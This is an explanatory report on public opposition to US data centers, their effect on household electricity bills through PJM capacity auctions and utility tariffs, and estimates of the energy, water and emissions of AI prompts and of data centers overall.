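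A second experiment supports the view that data centers are a proxy for the AI industry. The UVA National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) randomly assigned people to consider a data center, warehouse, landfill or nuclear plant. The researchers concluded that people judge the other facilities on their own pros and cons, but judge data centers by their opinion of the AI industry. People may dislike that industry because of its rich executives, chatbots or job losses, so their opposition doesn't necessarily reflect concern about catastrophic risk.

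The timing supports Masley's view. Between spring and summer 2026, opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points in the Annenberg surveys, while views of AI and demand for regulation barely changed. Such stable attitudes can't easily explain a sudden rise in opposition, but they can still help explain which people changed their minds. Distrust of AI may have made some people quicker to believe the large amount of bad news about data centers.

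On the current evidence, AI seems to be a real but secondary reason for the backlash. Better data could settle this:

- A survey that follows the same people over time could check whether those who distrusted AI at the start turned against data centers faster. Annenberg has done this for AI use, which did not predict later opposition, but using AI is a poor measure of fearing it.
- An experiment could describe one building, with the same noise, water use and power demand, as holding either AI servers or hospital records. Any difference in support would then come from what the servers do.
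- Pollsters could ask opponents whether they would be satisfied if the company built the same data center in another state.

In September 2026, Bowling Green State University's *BGSU Poll* (2026) of 1,000 likely voters in Ohio found that 75 percent opposed data centers in their own community, 63 percent opposed them in Ohio and 55 percent opposed them in the United States overall. Some people evidently object only to a data center nearby, but most respondents' opposition went beyond their own neighborhood. They could hold that view because of electricity prices or the climate, though, rather than concern about AI.

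### What changes people's answers?

Support for a moratorium depends heavily on which alternatives a poll offers. In the same Ohio poll, 78 percent favored a temporary ban until people know more about data centers' effects. About two-thirds of Oregon voters also backed a temporary block on AI data centers, according to *Oregonians are extremely skeptical of data centers, new polling suggests* (VanderHart, 2026). But when a July poll offered 2,202 registered voters nationwide a choice, only 23 percent chose a halt to all new construction, while 57 percent chose clear rules on transparency, community input and bills (ARI, *Data Center National Polling*, 2026). ARI, an advocacy group that works on AI policy, described the rules in more appealing terms than the moratorium. Even so, many people who support a ban when asked about it alone seem to want something milder.

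In the same poll, 58 percent of respondents said they would let a project go ahead if it disclosed its electricity use, paid for all the electrical infrastructure it needed and went through a public review, while 24 percent would still stop it. If companies could convince people that they would keep such promises, the majority against data centers might disappear. The people who remained opposed would matter most to AI safety advocates, but the poll doesn't show whether they object because of AI.

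Jobs and tax revenue are less persuasive. In The Center Square's *Poll* (2026), only 24 percent of voters said that local governments should encourage data centers because they bring jobs, tax revenue and support for the digital economy, while 62 percent said that governments should be cautious. Tax breaks are even less popular. In Ohio Northern University's 2026 poll, 65 percent opposed them and 15 percent supported them, and even most strong Republicans were opposed.

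Cleaner power may reduce opposition. Global Strategy Group's *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026) found voters much more receptive to data centers that run on wind and solar. The client was Climate Power, which wants that outcome, and polls that test a message deserve some suspicion anyway. Masley cited one in which support appeared to rise by 31 points after voters learned that a data center would recycle its water. Masley withdrew the point after a reader explained that the number measured how many people said they had become more supportive, which could mean a very small change.

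Researchers at the UVA National Security Institute asked people who didn't support a local data center how large a one-time tax rebate it would take to change their minds. The median answer was $10,000 per resident, but 22 percent wanted more than $1 million, which for most purposes amounts to a refusal.

### Does the issue decide votes?

Data centers are very unpopular in Ohio, but people who dislike them can still vote on other issues. In Bowling Green's October poll, data centers had a net favorability of −45, worse than that of billionaires. When voters chose the three issues that concerned them most, the leading answers were the economy (39 percent), inflation (30 percent), government corruption (28 percent) and health care (28 percent).

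Concerns about inflation and data centers partly overlap, though. In Ohio Northern University's October poll, 79 percent of Ohioans expected data centers to raise local water and electricity costs, so some voters who named inflation may have had data centers partly in mind. Brookings describes candidates who combined the cost of living, electricity rates and data centers into a single attack on their opponents.

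In one of November's local ballot measures, more than 87 percent of voters in Perry, Ohio, backed requiring developers to make financial commitments to the village before they get tax breaks, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*.

Some politicians have changed their position. Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, had generally supported data centers but signed an order restricting them after a Republican opponent called him too friendly to technology companies.

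## Do data centers raise household electricity bills?

In PJM, the largest US grid, data centers have raised household bills since mid-2025. PJM serves about 66 million people in 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois, and in the District of Columbia. Nationally, the best evidence stops at 2024 and suggests that data centers had lowered rates slightly. Both findings can be true because a large new customer adds costs to a power system but also helps pay for it, and the balance depends mostly on whether the system has spare capacity.

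### How a data center's demand reaches other people's bills

Grid operators run the cheapest power plants first, and the most expensive plant they need at any moment usually sets the wholesale price for all of them. A data center runs day and night, so operators need the expensive plants during more hours. Those plants mostly burn natural gas, and if enough of them run, the price of gas can rise too. Electricity prices also vary by location, because when a power line is full, operators have to use costlier plants nearby. *Don't Blame the Data Centers*, a study of California's grid, estimates that the first data center at a location raised the congestion part of the local wholesale price by $2.30 per megawatt-hour, or 0.23 cents per kilowatt-hour, in its first year.

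In regions with a capacity market, customers pay separately for plants to be available at peak times. Every plant that wins the capacity auction gets the same price, including plants whose construction costs were paid off decades ago. So if new demand raises the price, customers pay more for all the capacity they were already buying.

Utilities also build substations, lines and, in many states, power plants to serve new customers, and regulators let them recover the cost over decades. A data center often pays for the equipment that only it uses, but all customers share the cost of larger upgrades. If the data center never opens, or uses half the power it asked for, the remaining customers may have to pay for the unneeded equipment.

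This risk is serious because much of the demand is speculative. In Texas, developers had asked to connect about 1,800 projects totaling 474 GW, more than five times the state's record peak demand. When the state asked 377 companies for details, only 28 replied. These figures come from *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (Depp, 2026), which argues against moratoria from a free-market point of view.

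A new customer can also lower bills, because much of a power system's cost is fixed. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on plants and wires and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so customers pay an average of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data center then buys another 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If serving it adds $100 million to the utility's annual costs, the average falls to about 9.2 cents. If it adds $300 million, the average rises to about 10.8 cents. If it adds $200 million, the average stays at 10 cents, because the new electricity costs as much per kilowatt-hour as the old.

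Large customers usually pay less per unit of electricity than households do. A data center can raise household bills if it pays less than it adds to the cost of supplying everyone.

### What happened in PJM's capacity auctions

PJM buys capacity for a year that starts in June and prices it in dollars per megawatt-day, the cost of keeping one megawatt available for one day. The prices and total charges below come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, calculated the amounts attributable to data centers.

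| Year of delivery | Price per MW-day | Total charges | Due to data centers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | – | – |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | 64% |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | 45% |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 40% |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 38% |

Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) attributes $29.4 billion, or 46 percent of the charges over the four expensive auctions, to data centers. The monitor compared each auction's cost with what it would have been without any existing or forecast data centers. The $29.4 billion therefore includes the effect of data centers that opened years ago and some money that data centers pay for their own capacity, so households will pay only part of it.

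The share has fallen even though data center demand in PJM's forecasts rose from about 7,900 MW to 21,500 MW. The likely reason is a price cap. In December 2024, Governor Shapiro of Pennsylvania filed a complaint that PJM's maximum price was unreasonable, and PJM agreed to a lower one. The last two auctions ended at the cap, so more data centers could not raise the price further. PJM estimates that without the cap the latest price would have been $554.72 in most of the region, and the total $13.3 billion higher. According to the American Public Power Association, the cap covers four auctions, one of which has not yet been held.

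High prices are supposed to attract new power plants but have so far attracted very few. In the latest auction, PJM bought only about 525 MW from new plants and upgrades to existing ones, and fell more than 6,800 MW short of the capacity it wanted. Nearly all the money will go to plants that already exist. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), from New Jersey's utility regulator, suggests that investors are wary because nobody knows how much data center demand will materialize and because PJM keeps considering changes to its rules. PJM warns that the price cap can also reduce investment.

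### How much of the increase is the data centers' fault?

Besides the growth of data centers, two changes by PJM reduced supply before the first big price jump. Synapse Energy Economics' *Drivers of PJM's Capacity Market Price Surge and the DC Impact* (2025), written for Washington's consumer advocate, points out that PJM had revised how much capacity it credits to each plant. PJM had also made special arrangements to keep some plants open and left those plants out of the auction.

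The consulting firm E3 estimated that growth in peak demand, mainly from data centers, caused about half of that first jump. Depp, who reports the estimate, notes that the data center industry's trade group paid for the study. E3's figure is still fairly close to the monitor's 64 percent, although E3 divided the price increase among its causes, while the monitor calculated how much smaller the total would have been without data centers.

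In a market this tight, either less demand or more supply could have prevented much of the increase. High demand and short supply can therefore each look responsible for most of it, so no single way of dividing the responsibility between them is really correct.

In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) put most of the blame on PJM. They rebuilt the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy and estimate that its errors cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. If they are right, PJM could have served the same data centers for much less under better rules. But customers had to pay the prices that the actual rules produced, and under those rules the new demand was expensive.

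Capacity is only one part of the wholesale cost of power. In the first half of 2026, the total wholesale cost averaged $114.50 per megawatt-hour, up from $76.16 a year earlier. Monitoring Analytics estimates that it would have been $103.40 without data centers' effect on the capacity auctions, so that effect explains at most 29 percent of the increase. Energy prices rose by more than capacity prices did, partly because of an unusually expensive January, when the total cost reached $191.

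Data centers probably also contributed to the rise in energy prices. The monitor's estimate excludes that contribution, along with any effect on transmission (Utility Dive, 2026). However, Monitoring Analytics' *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) attributes 58.5 percent of the increase in energy prices in 2025 to fuel and related supplies.

### What $300 per megawatt-day costs a household

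Between 2024/25 and 2026/27 the capacity price rose from $28.92 to $329.17, or by about $300 per megawatt-day. Take a household that adds 2 kilowatts, or 0.002 MW, to demand when the grid is at its peak, perhaps because its air conditioner is running:

0.002 MW × $300 per MW-day × 365 days = $219 a year

That is about $18 a month if the supplier passes on the whole increase. The increase would be slightly smaller, about $205 a year, after accounting for how PJM measures capacity. PJM discounts each plant's capacity for the chance that it will fail when needed, and sets its price per megawatt of this discounted capacity. In the last two auctions, each megawatt of peak demand required only about 0.93 or 0.94 MW of discounted capacity.

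The starting price was also unusually low. PJM's auctions for the seven years through 2024/25 averaged about $85. Measured from that average, the increase is closer to $180 a year. PJM has since changed how it credits capacity, so the older prices are only roughly comparable.

Data centers caused only part of the increase. At $329.17, the household's full capacity charge is about $240 a year before the discount. If data centers were responsible for 45 percent of that, as the monitor's figures for that year imply, they would cost this household about $108 a year, or $9 a month. The true figure is probably a little lower, because data centers pay some of the extra charges themselves. Without the price cap, the household would pay about $168 more in 2028/29.

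Actual bills can differ a lot from this example. NRG (2025), an electricity supplier, explains that a business's capacity cost is the local rate multiplied by its own contribution to peak demand. Most households instead pay a price per kilowatt-hour that averages the cost over many customers, so a family that turns off its air conditioner on the hottest afternoon may save very little on capacity.

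Contracts can also delay the increase. A household with a fixed-price plan may see no change until it renews, and suppliers that bought power in advance will pass on the increase gradually. Some utilities own power plants, so they receive the high capacity price as well as paying it, and regulators may credit that revenue to customers. PJM cautions that its $16.4 billion total is not what customers will pay, because long-term contracts and utilities' own plants protect many of them from the auction price.

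### Why national studies found lower rates

For several years, the retail prices that households pay tended to rise less in states where electricity use was growing, according to *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States*, a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study by Wiser, O’Shaughnessy and colleagues (2025). Hledik (2026) used the same research in *The Role of Load Growth in Electricity Price Trends*, a presentation from the consulting firm Brattle, to show that the average US price had risen only about as fast as inflation.

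A comparison like this can't show that growth in demand kept prices down. Companies may build data centers where they expect electricity to stay cheap, in which case low prices attracted the demand.

Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, tried to get around this problem with what economists call an instrument, something that affects where companies build data centers but has no other effect on electricity prices. They chose the length of interstate highway planned for each state in 1947. The planners did not base those routes on electricity prices, and the researchers controlled for each state's population and economy.

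One study, using data from 2015 to 2024, estimated that a 10 percent increase in a state's data center capacity lowered its average residential electricity price by about 0.4 percent. The data centers added between 2019 and 2024 would have lowered the average customer's rates by about 6 percent. This finding fits the experience of Virginia, where data centers use over a fifth of the electricity but rates rose about as much as the national average.

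The exact size of the effect is uncertain. Planned highways are a fairly weak predictor of data center growth, with a test statistic of 7.8 where economists usually want at least 10, though a test designed for weak instruments still ruled out a price increase. A more basic problem is that the 1947 highway plan may have affected electricity prices in some other way, such as through the industries that grew up along the roads, and no statistical test can fully settle whether it did. Watten works for EPRI, a research institute that utilities help to fund, but the calculation doesn't rely on a utility's forecast.

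The period matters most because the data end in 2024, before PJM's high capacity prices took effect in June 2025. Until then, many utilities had spare capacity in their plants and lines, which is when spreading fixed costs over more customers works best. Watten and colleagues warn that limits on supply could reverse their result, and this seems to have happened in PJM. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, a literature review from Columbia University, finds that average prices rose faster than inflation in 2025, for reasons that varied by region and were not limited to demand.

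*Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, simulated which power plants run in each hour, with and without data centers. It found that existing data centers had raised wholesale prices by an average of 3 to 5 percent nationwide, and by much more near the largest clusters. If companies build all the data centers they have proposed and use them heavily, wholesale prices could rise by about 50 percent by 2028. Retail prices can still fall when wholesale prices rise, because household bills also cover the fixed cost of the wires, which can be spread over more electricity sales.

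Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modeled how 371 announced projects, which would need 38.9 GW by 2030, would affect household electricity costs in Texas from May to October. In their main case, costs rose by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $16 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices caused 68 percent of the increase and new transmission caused the rest. When the researchers used weather from other recent years, the increase ranged from 1.28 to 2.26 cents.

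Texas probably won't get all 371 projects, since so many proposals there are speculative. But even with only a quarter of the planned data centers, the wholesale part of the increase was 0.67 cents, compared with 1.12 cents for all of them.

The location of new power plants made a bigger difference. If companies could build gas plants next to the data centers, the total increase fell to 0.92 cents, although people nearby would then live close to a gas plant. In the model, data centers also share fixed costs. When Zhou and colleagues assumed that data centers paid none of the shared transmission costs, the increase for households grew to 1.87 cents.

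### What large-load tariffs can and can't do

Utilities adopted at least 38 large-load tariffs between 2018 and early 2026, 30 of them in 2025 and 2026, according to E3. The usual terms include long contracts, minimum bills, payments toward construction, financial guarantees and fees for leaving early.

AEP Ohio's tariff, which state regulators approved in July 2025, is a good example. It applies to new data centers that need more than 25 MW. Each must pay for at least 85 percent of the power it has signed up for, even if it uses less. A data center that reserved 200 MW and used only 80 would pay for 170. This requirement lasts for up to 12 years, including up to four years in which the data center can build up to full demand. The data center must also prove that it can afford these payments, and it must pay a fee if it cancels.

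These terms protect other customers well from having to pay for unused equipment. They also discourage developers from reserving power for projects they may never build. Because the regulator can enforce a tariff, it is more dependable than a company's promise to cover its own costs.

However, AEP Ohio's tariff doesn't address the capacity price. AEP Ohio is part of PJM, so its household customers face higher capacity costs when demand from data centers, whether in Ohio or Virginia, raises the auction price. This happens even if every data center in Ohio pays for its own wires. A state regulator can't fix this with a tariff for one utility.

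Monitoring Analytics therefore wants PJM to take data centers out of the ordinary auction. They would bring their own new power plants or buy capacity from new plants in a separate auction, under 15-year contracts that put none of the risk on other customers. Data centers that did neither would be the first to lose power in a shortage. In August 2026, PJM sent federal regulators its own plan for an extra auction, but the plan depends on states to keep costs from shifting to households, according to Howland (2026), in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*. Monitoring Analytics had warned in March that other proposals for such an auction would make ordinary customers insure data centers for free.

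Some regulators expect a good tariff to lower bills. Depp reports that Georgia's regulators approved a plan that should save a typical household about $50 a year, largely because of revenue from new large customers. In Louisiana, the utility Entergy projects that its contracts for a Meta data center will benefit customers by about $2.65 billion over 20 years. Both forecasts depend on the data centers using and paying for about as much power as planned. E3 found that four existing Amazon sites paid their utilities an average of $3.4 million a year more than they cost to serve. This is encouraging, but the sample is small and covers only one company.

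### How bills became an election issue in Georgia

Georgia voters have more say over their electricity rates than most Americans because they elect the five members of the Public Service Commission, which sets Georgia Power's rates and decides which power plants it can build. Democrats won two seats on the Republican-controlled commission in special elections in November 2025. Utility bills were a central issue, along with the data centers that many voters blamed for them. Ruddock reports that Democrats kept those seats and won a third in November 2026, which gave them control for the first time since 1996.

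The evidence that data centers had already raised bills is weaker for Georgia than for PJM. Georgia Power isn't part of PJM and doesn't buy capacity in its auctions. Its customers were also paying for two new nuclear reactors at Plant Vogtle that were finished years late and far over budget. The main danger from data centers in Georgia is that the utility will build power plants and lines for demand that never arrives. Voters could reasonably worry about that even while regulators were forecasting savings.

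The new majority can demand stricter contracts from data centers, or refuse to let Georgia Power charge households for plants it builds to serve data centers. It can't easily undo costs that earlier commissioners approved. Georgia's next governor, Keisha Lance Bottoms, has called for a statewide pause in data center construction.

A bill on the issue, the Ratepayer Protection Act, had also advanced in the U.S. House of Representatives by July 2026, according to Brookings.

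## How much energy and water does AI use?

People who argue about AI's use of electricity and water are often answering different questions, and a correct answer to one doesn't settle the others. Some mean a single prompt, which uses very little. Others mean all US data centers together, which used 4.4 percent of the country's electricity in 2023 and may use more than a tenth by 2030. People who live next to a proposed site want to know how it would affect their aquifer or their neighborhood's air.

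### How the estimate for one prompt fell from 3 watt-hours to 0.3

For about two years, the usual figure for a ChatGPT prompt was 3 Wh, ten times the 0.3 Wh that Google reported in 2009 for a web search. It came from a 2023 commentary by the researcher Alex de Vries. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use* traces it to an analyst's calculation that assumed answers of about 1,500 words (2,000 tokens). Most answers are far shorter. The calculation also assumed older chips, and de Vries assumed they ran at full power.

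Epoch AI redid the estimate in 2025 for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model:

- An answer of 500 tokens takes about 100 trillion calculations, which is two for each token and each of the roughly 100 billion parameters (internal numbers) that the model uses at a time.
- An Nvidia H100 chip could do that in 0.1 seconds at top speed. Chips that answer prompts reach perhaps 10 percent of top speed, so the answer takes about one second of a chip's time.
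- With its share of the server and the cooling, each chip draws up to 1,500 watts, and about 70 percent of that on average. One second at 1,050 watts is about 0.3 Wh.

OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its models, so the number of parameters is an educated guess. Other defensible assumptions give energy estimates ranging from 0.1 to 4 Wh.

Two companies then published figures of their own. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the average query uses about 0.34 Wh and a fifteenth of a teaspoon of water. Mytton, in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, welcomed the number but complained that Altman had not explained how OpenAI calculated it or what it covered.

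*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini app used 0.24 Wh in May 2025, based on the measured power draw of the machines serving the app. AI chips used 0.14 Wh of that, and the servers' ordinary processors and memory used 0.06 Wh. Idle machines kept ready for surges in traffic used 0.02 Wh, and cooling and other overhead used another 0.02 Wh. Counting only the AI chips, and only in Google's most efficient data centers, would have given 0.10 Wh.

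| Estimate for one chat prompt | Energy | Counts | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Vries, 2023 | 3 Wh | Servers at full power | Cooling, training |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 0.3 Wh | Servers, cooling | Training |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 0.34 Wh (average) | Not stated | Not stated |
| Google, 2025 | 0.24 Wh (median) | Servers, idle machines, cooling | Training, outside networks, users' devices |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 0.6 Wh | Running the model, plus a share of developing it | Not stated |

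The last row comes from Ostrovsky, whose estimate is for a 100-word message to a free chatbot.

Google chose a median because a small number of prompts use far more energy than the rest. The median describes a typical prompt, but multiplying it by the number of prompts won't give Google's total energy use. Suppose 99 prompts use 0.24 Wh each and one long task uses 150 Wh. The median is still 0.24 Wh, but the average is about 1.7 Wh.

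Independent estimates of the energy used for an ordinary AI chat answer agree fairly well. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collected 134 published estimates of the energy AI uses for various tasks. Five independent ones for an ordinary chat answer from a major service fell between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2026) estimated a median of 0.31 Wh and found that some prominent estimates were 4 to 20 times too high.

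Many of the high numbers came from tests that didn't resemble a commercial service. In 2022, for example, researchers measured about 4 Wh per prompt for a model called BLOOM, but their system answered one prompt at a time. Commercial services process many prompts together on the same chips, so each prompt uses much less energy.

### Does a chatbot use a bottle of water?

The "bottle of water" claim comes from Li and colleagues, who estimated that GPT-3, a model from 2020, consumed a 500-milliliter (mL) bottle for every 10 to 50 medium-length answers, or 10 to 50 mL each. Google estimates that its median prompt consumes 0.26 mL, about five drops.

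The estimates differ partly because GPT-3 was a much less efficient system and partly because they cover different uses of water. Li and colleagues included the water that power plants evaporate to generate the electricity, while Elsworth and colleagues counted only the water that Google's data centers evaporate for cooling, at 1.15 liters per kilowatt-hour.

Adding the water used by power plants would raise Google's number, but not by enough to close the gap. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that a 100 MW data center uses 340,000 gallons a day off site, or about half a liter per kilowatt-hour, which would bring a prompt to about 0.4 mL. Some estimates of off-site water use also count evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs and are several times higher. Those might bring the total to around 1 mL.

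One recent estimate is still close to the old one. The French company Mistral AI reported 45 mL of water for a 400-token answer from its assistant. That figure comes from a life-cycle analysis, which tries to include making the hardware as well as using it. This probably explains some of the difference. Estimates of water use are much less settled than estimates of energy use.

### What fifty prompts a day add up to

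Take someone who sends 50 ordinary prompts a day, every day of the year:

50 prompts × 0.24 Wh × 365 days = 4,380 Wh, or about 4.4 kilowatt-hours a year

An average US household uses 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year. The prompts use about 0.04 percent of that, or what the household uses in under four hours. Including the person's share of developing the model brings the total to 0.6 Wh per prompt, or about 11 kilowatt-hours a year, which is 0.1 percent of the household's use. Cooling uses 4.7 liters of water a year, roughly one flush of an efficient toilet.

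Someone who uses AI this way would save very little electricity or water by giving it up. But this calculation applies only to short text answers, and heavy users increasingly do other things with AI.

### Reasoning, video and agents

Bahi converted the published estimates to a common basis, counting servers and cooling but not training or idle machines:

| Task | Typical energy | Range | Compared with a short chat answer |
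|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 0.16–0.99 Wh | 1 |
| One image | 1.2 Wh | 0.63–13 Wh | 3.6 times |
| Chat about a long document | 2.9 Wh | 2.5–6.0 Wh | 8.5 times |
| Answer from a reasoning model | 4.7 Wh | 1.1–34 Wh | 14 times |
| One short video | 124 Wh | 4.3–944 Wh | 360 times |
| One task given to an AI agent | 150 Wh | 60–290 Wh | 440 times |

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of working before it answers, and every token takes energy. Estimates further down the table rest on weaker evidence. Nine of the ten estimates behind the reasoning figure come from a single modeling study. The video figure comes from open models at modest resolutions, and its highest estimate is 220 times its lowest.

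The agent figure comes from one person's use. Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* reprints an August 2026 article by the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather, who analyzed eight weeks of his own logs from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Hausfather typed 1,138 prompts. To carry them out, the agent called the model more than 14,000 times and processed 3.2 billion tokens, 96 percent of which came from reprocessing, at each step, everything it had done so far.

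The logs record exact token counts but not energy use, and Anthropic publishes no energy figures, so Hausfather had to assume how much energy rereading text takes. His main estimate put it at 10 percent of the energy of reading new text, because AI companies charge about 10 percent as much for it. He also considered a range of 1 to 25 percent. He estimated that the eight weeks used about 170 kilowatt-hours, with a range of 70 to 330.

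Over a year, that would be about a tenth of an average household's electricity. Most people use AI far less, and Hausfather acknowledges being an unusually heavy user. Another programmer's typical session with the same tool used about 41 Wh, compared with about 600 Wh for Hausfather's. Still, one agent task a day, at 150 Wh, uses about 12 times as much electricity as the 50 daily prompts.

### Why small prompts don't settle the total

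In December 2024, ChatGPT users were sending about a billion messages a day. Answering them takes an average of 14 MW, at 0.34 Wh per message. Even ten times as many messages would need about a seventh as much power as the computers at Amazon's site for Anthropic in Indiana, so ordinary chat can't be the reason companies are building gigawatt data centers.

Data centers use much of their electricity for things other than running chatbots. The research firm Gartner expects servers designed for AI to use only 31 percent of data centers' electricity in 2026, and a lot of that share goes to developing models. According to Ostrovsky, training the final version of xAI's Grok 4 used as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year, not counting earlier experiments.

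The rest depends on what people ask AI to do. If a billion people each use *E* watt-hours a day, their average power in gigawatts is *E* divided by 24. Fifty short prompts each, at 0.24 Wh per prompt, would come to 0.5 GW. Twenty short prompts and ten agent tasks each would come to about 63 GW, almost as much as Bahi calculates all the world's data centers will use on average in 2026. Nobody expects a billion people to use agents that heavily soon, and efficiency is improving quickly. But the total can become very large even if each prompt still uses little energy for most people.

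### How much electricity do data centers use in total?

The world's data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, 17 percent more than in 2024, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026). Electricity use at sites focused on AI grew by 50 percent. The IEA expects the total to reach 950 TWh in 2030, about 3 percent of the world's electricity, while Gartner expects more than 1,200 TWh.

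Data centers in the United States used 176 TWh of electricity in 2023. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, projects that they will use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8 percent of the country's electricity. This main estimate is based on planned equipment shipments and the power each device uses, and the full range is 521 to 843 TWh. If AI servers work harder and draw more power when idle than the main estimate assumes, it rises to 782 TWh.

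The American and global projections are hard to reconcile. If both main estimates were right, the United States would use 68 percent of the world's data center electricity in 2030, up from about 40 percent in 2023 and 2024. More likely, the IEA's global estimate is too low, Berkeley Lab's American estimate is too high, or both.

Longer forecasts are even less stable. In July 2026, the research firm BloombergNEF projected that US data centers would need 194 GW in 2035 (James 2026, *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*). Seven months earlier, it had projected 106 GW, already 36 percent more than its April 2025 forecast. A forecast that changes this much mostly reflects how many projects developers have recently announced, many of them speculative.

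Estimates of current use are uncertain too. A Harvard-led team identified 403 hyperscale data centers and estimated their electricity use from their size and power capacity. Fortune's *Data centers went from about 3% of Oregon's electricity use* (2026) reports a total of about 82 TWh for the year, which began in May 2024 according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers Used 1.8% of Electricity in 2024-25* (2026). This total is less than half of Berkeley Lab's figure for 2023 because the team included only hyperscale sites it could verify. In Virginia, the team attributed about 15 percent of electricity sales to these sites, while the state's largest utility estimates that data centers bought 28 percent of the power it sold there in 2025.

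Demand is also more concentrated in some states than national averages show. Data centers used about 3 percent of Oregon's electricity in 2015 and about 23 percent in 2025, and they accounted for roughly 96 percent of the growth in the state's electricity sales after 2020. Nationally, Ostrovsky puts AI at only a few percent of electricity use, well below air conditioning at 12 percent.

### Greenhouse gas emissions

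The Harvard-led team estimated that the 403 sites caused about 26 million metric tons of carbon dioxide in a year. Udinmwen (2026), in *So much for green AI*, reports that 54 percent of their power came from fossil fuels, including 15 percent from coal. Dividing emissions by electricity use gives about 315 grams per kilowatt-hour, slightly below the US average of about 340. Ostrovsky, however, estimates that data centers' electricity is slightly dirtier than the grid's. Both estimates are close to the grid average, so data centers' emissions are high mainly because they use so much electricity.

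Data centers worldwide cause less than 1 percent of all carbon dioxide emissions. The IEA expects their emissions to double to about 350 million metric tons in 2035, which would be about 2 percent of emissions from electricity.

In *The Global Energy and Emissions Footprint of AI Diffusion*, Kolasi and Damiani (2026) estimate that AI alone accounts for 1.2 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2026, more than five times what they say others had reported. That would be over 600 million metric tons, well above the IEA's projection for all data centers in 2035. They must be counting much more than data centers' electricity, or making very different assumptions about it. The IEA's lower figure is easier to trust because the agency tracks both data centers and the power systems that supply them.

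Companies' own emissions figures depend on whether they take credit for the clean electricity they buy. Google does, and reports emissions of 0.03 grams for its median prompt. Based on the grids its data centers actually use, the figure would be about 0.09 grams. Both amounts are tiny for one person, but a threefold difference matters a lot for a company's total emissions.

### When does a data center strain local water or air?

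A data center can strain a small local utility's water supply if it cools by evaporation and uses the most water on hot days, when everyone else needs more too. The same data center may have little effect if it is next to a large lake or uses cooling that evaporates almost no water.

In The Dalles, Oregon, Google's data centers used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin will be much larger, but the company says most of it uses a closed cooling loop that recirculates the same water after a single fill. If that works as described, the campus will take little water from the local supply, though power plants elsewhere will still use water to generate its electricity. Google has committed to air cooling for new data centers where water is scarce, according to Elsworth and colleagues. Air cooling takes more electricity, which may add to another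 local problem.

Jeffrey, the Colorado mayor, wrote that one large data center can use as much water as all of Lochbuie. According to the IEA, a 100 MW data center uses an average of 190,000 gallons a day on site. That equals the home use of about 630 American families, at the Environmental Protection Agency's figure of roughly 300 gallons a day per family. At the same rate, a gigawatt campus would use as much as about 6,300 families, or a small town. His claim is therefore plausible for a very large site with ordinary cooling, but not for a small site or one that evaporates little water.

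A data center's air pollution depends mostly on where its electricity comes from. In Memphis, xAI powered its Colossus 1 data center with gas turbines that reportedly had no pollution controls. University of Tennessee researchers found that nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, spiked in nearby neighborhoods after the turbines arrived. Ostrovsky points out that many other data centers use grid power or are far from where people live. Apart from emissions from backup generators, data centers on the grid cause most of their air pollution at power plants, which may be in another county or state.

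More places could soon have turbines like those in Memphis. Grid connections are slow, so developers are planning to generate power on site. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas generation to power data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. By April 2026, about a fifth of the US projects had started clearing land or building.

### Published errors and the case for disclosure

Some widely repeated claims about AI's energy and water use were wrong. In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao wrote that a data center Google had proposed near Santiago, Chile, would use about a thousand times as much water as the surrounding municipality's residents. Masley found the error, a confusion between liters and cubic meters, and Hao acknowledged it. With the units corrected, the data center would use about as much water as those residents, or less, which could still be a good reason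 to object to it.

Masley also criticizes a well-known headline about taps that ran dry near a data center. The article was about the data center's construction, but readers would naturally assume from the headline that its daily operation had used up the water. Construction can damage a neighbor's well, so the residents may still have had a real complaint.

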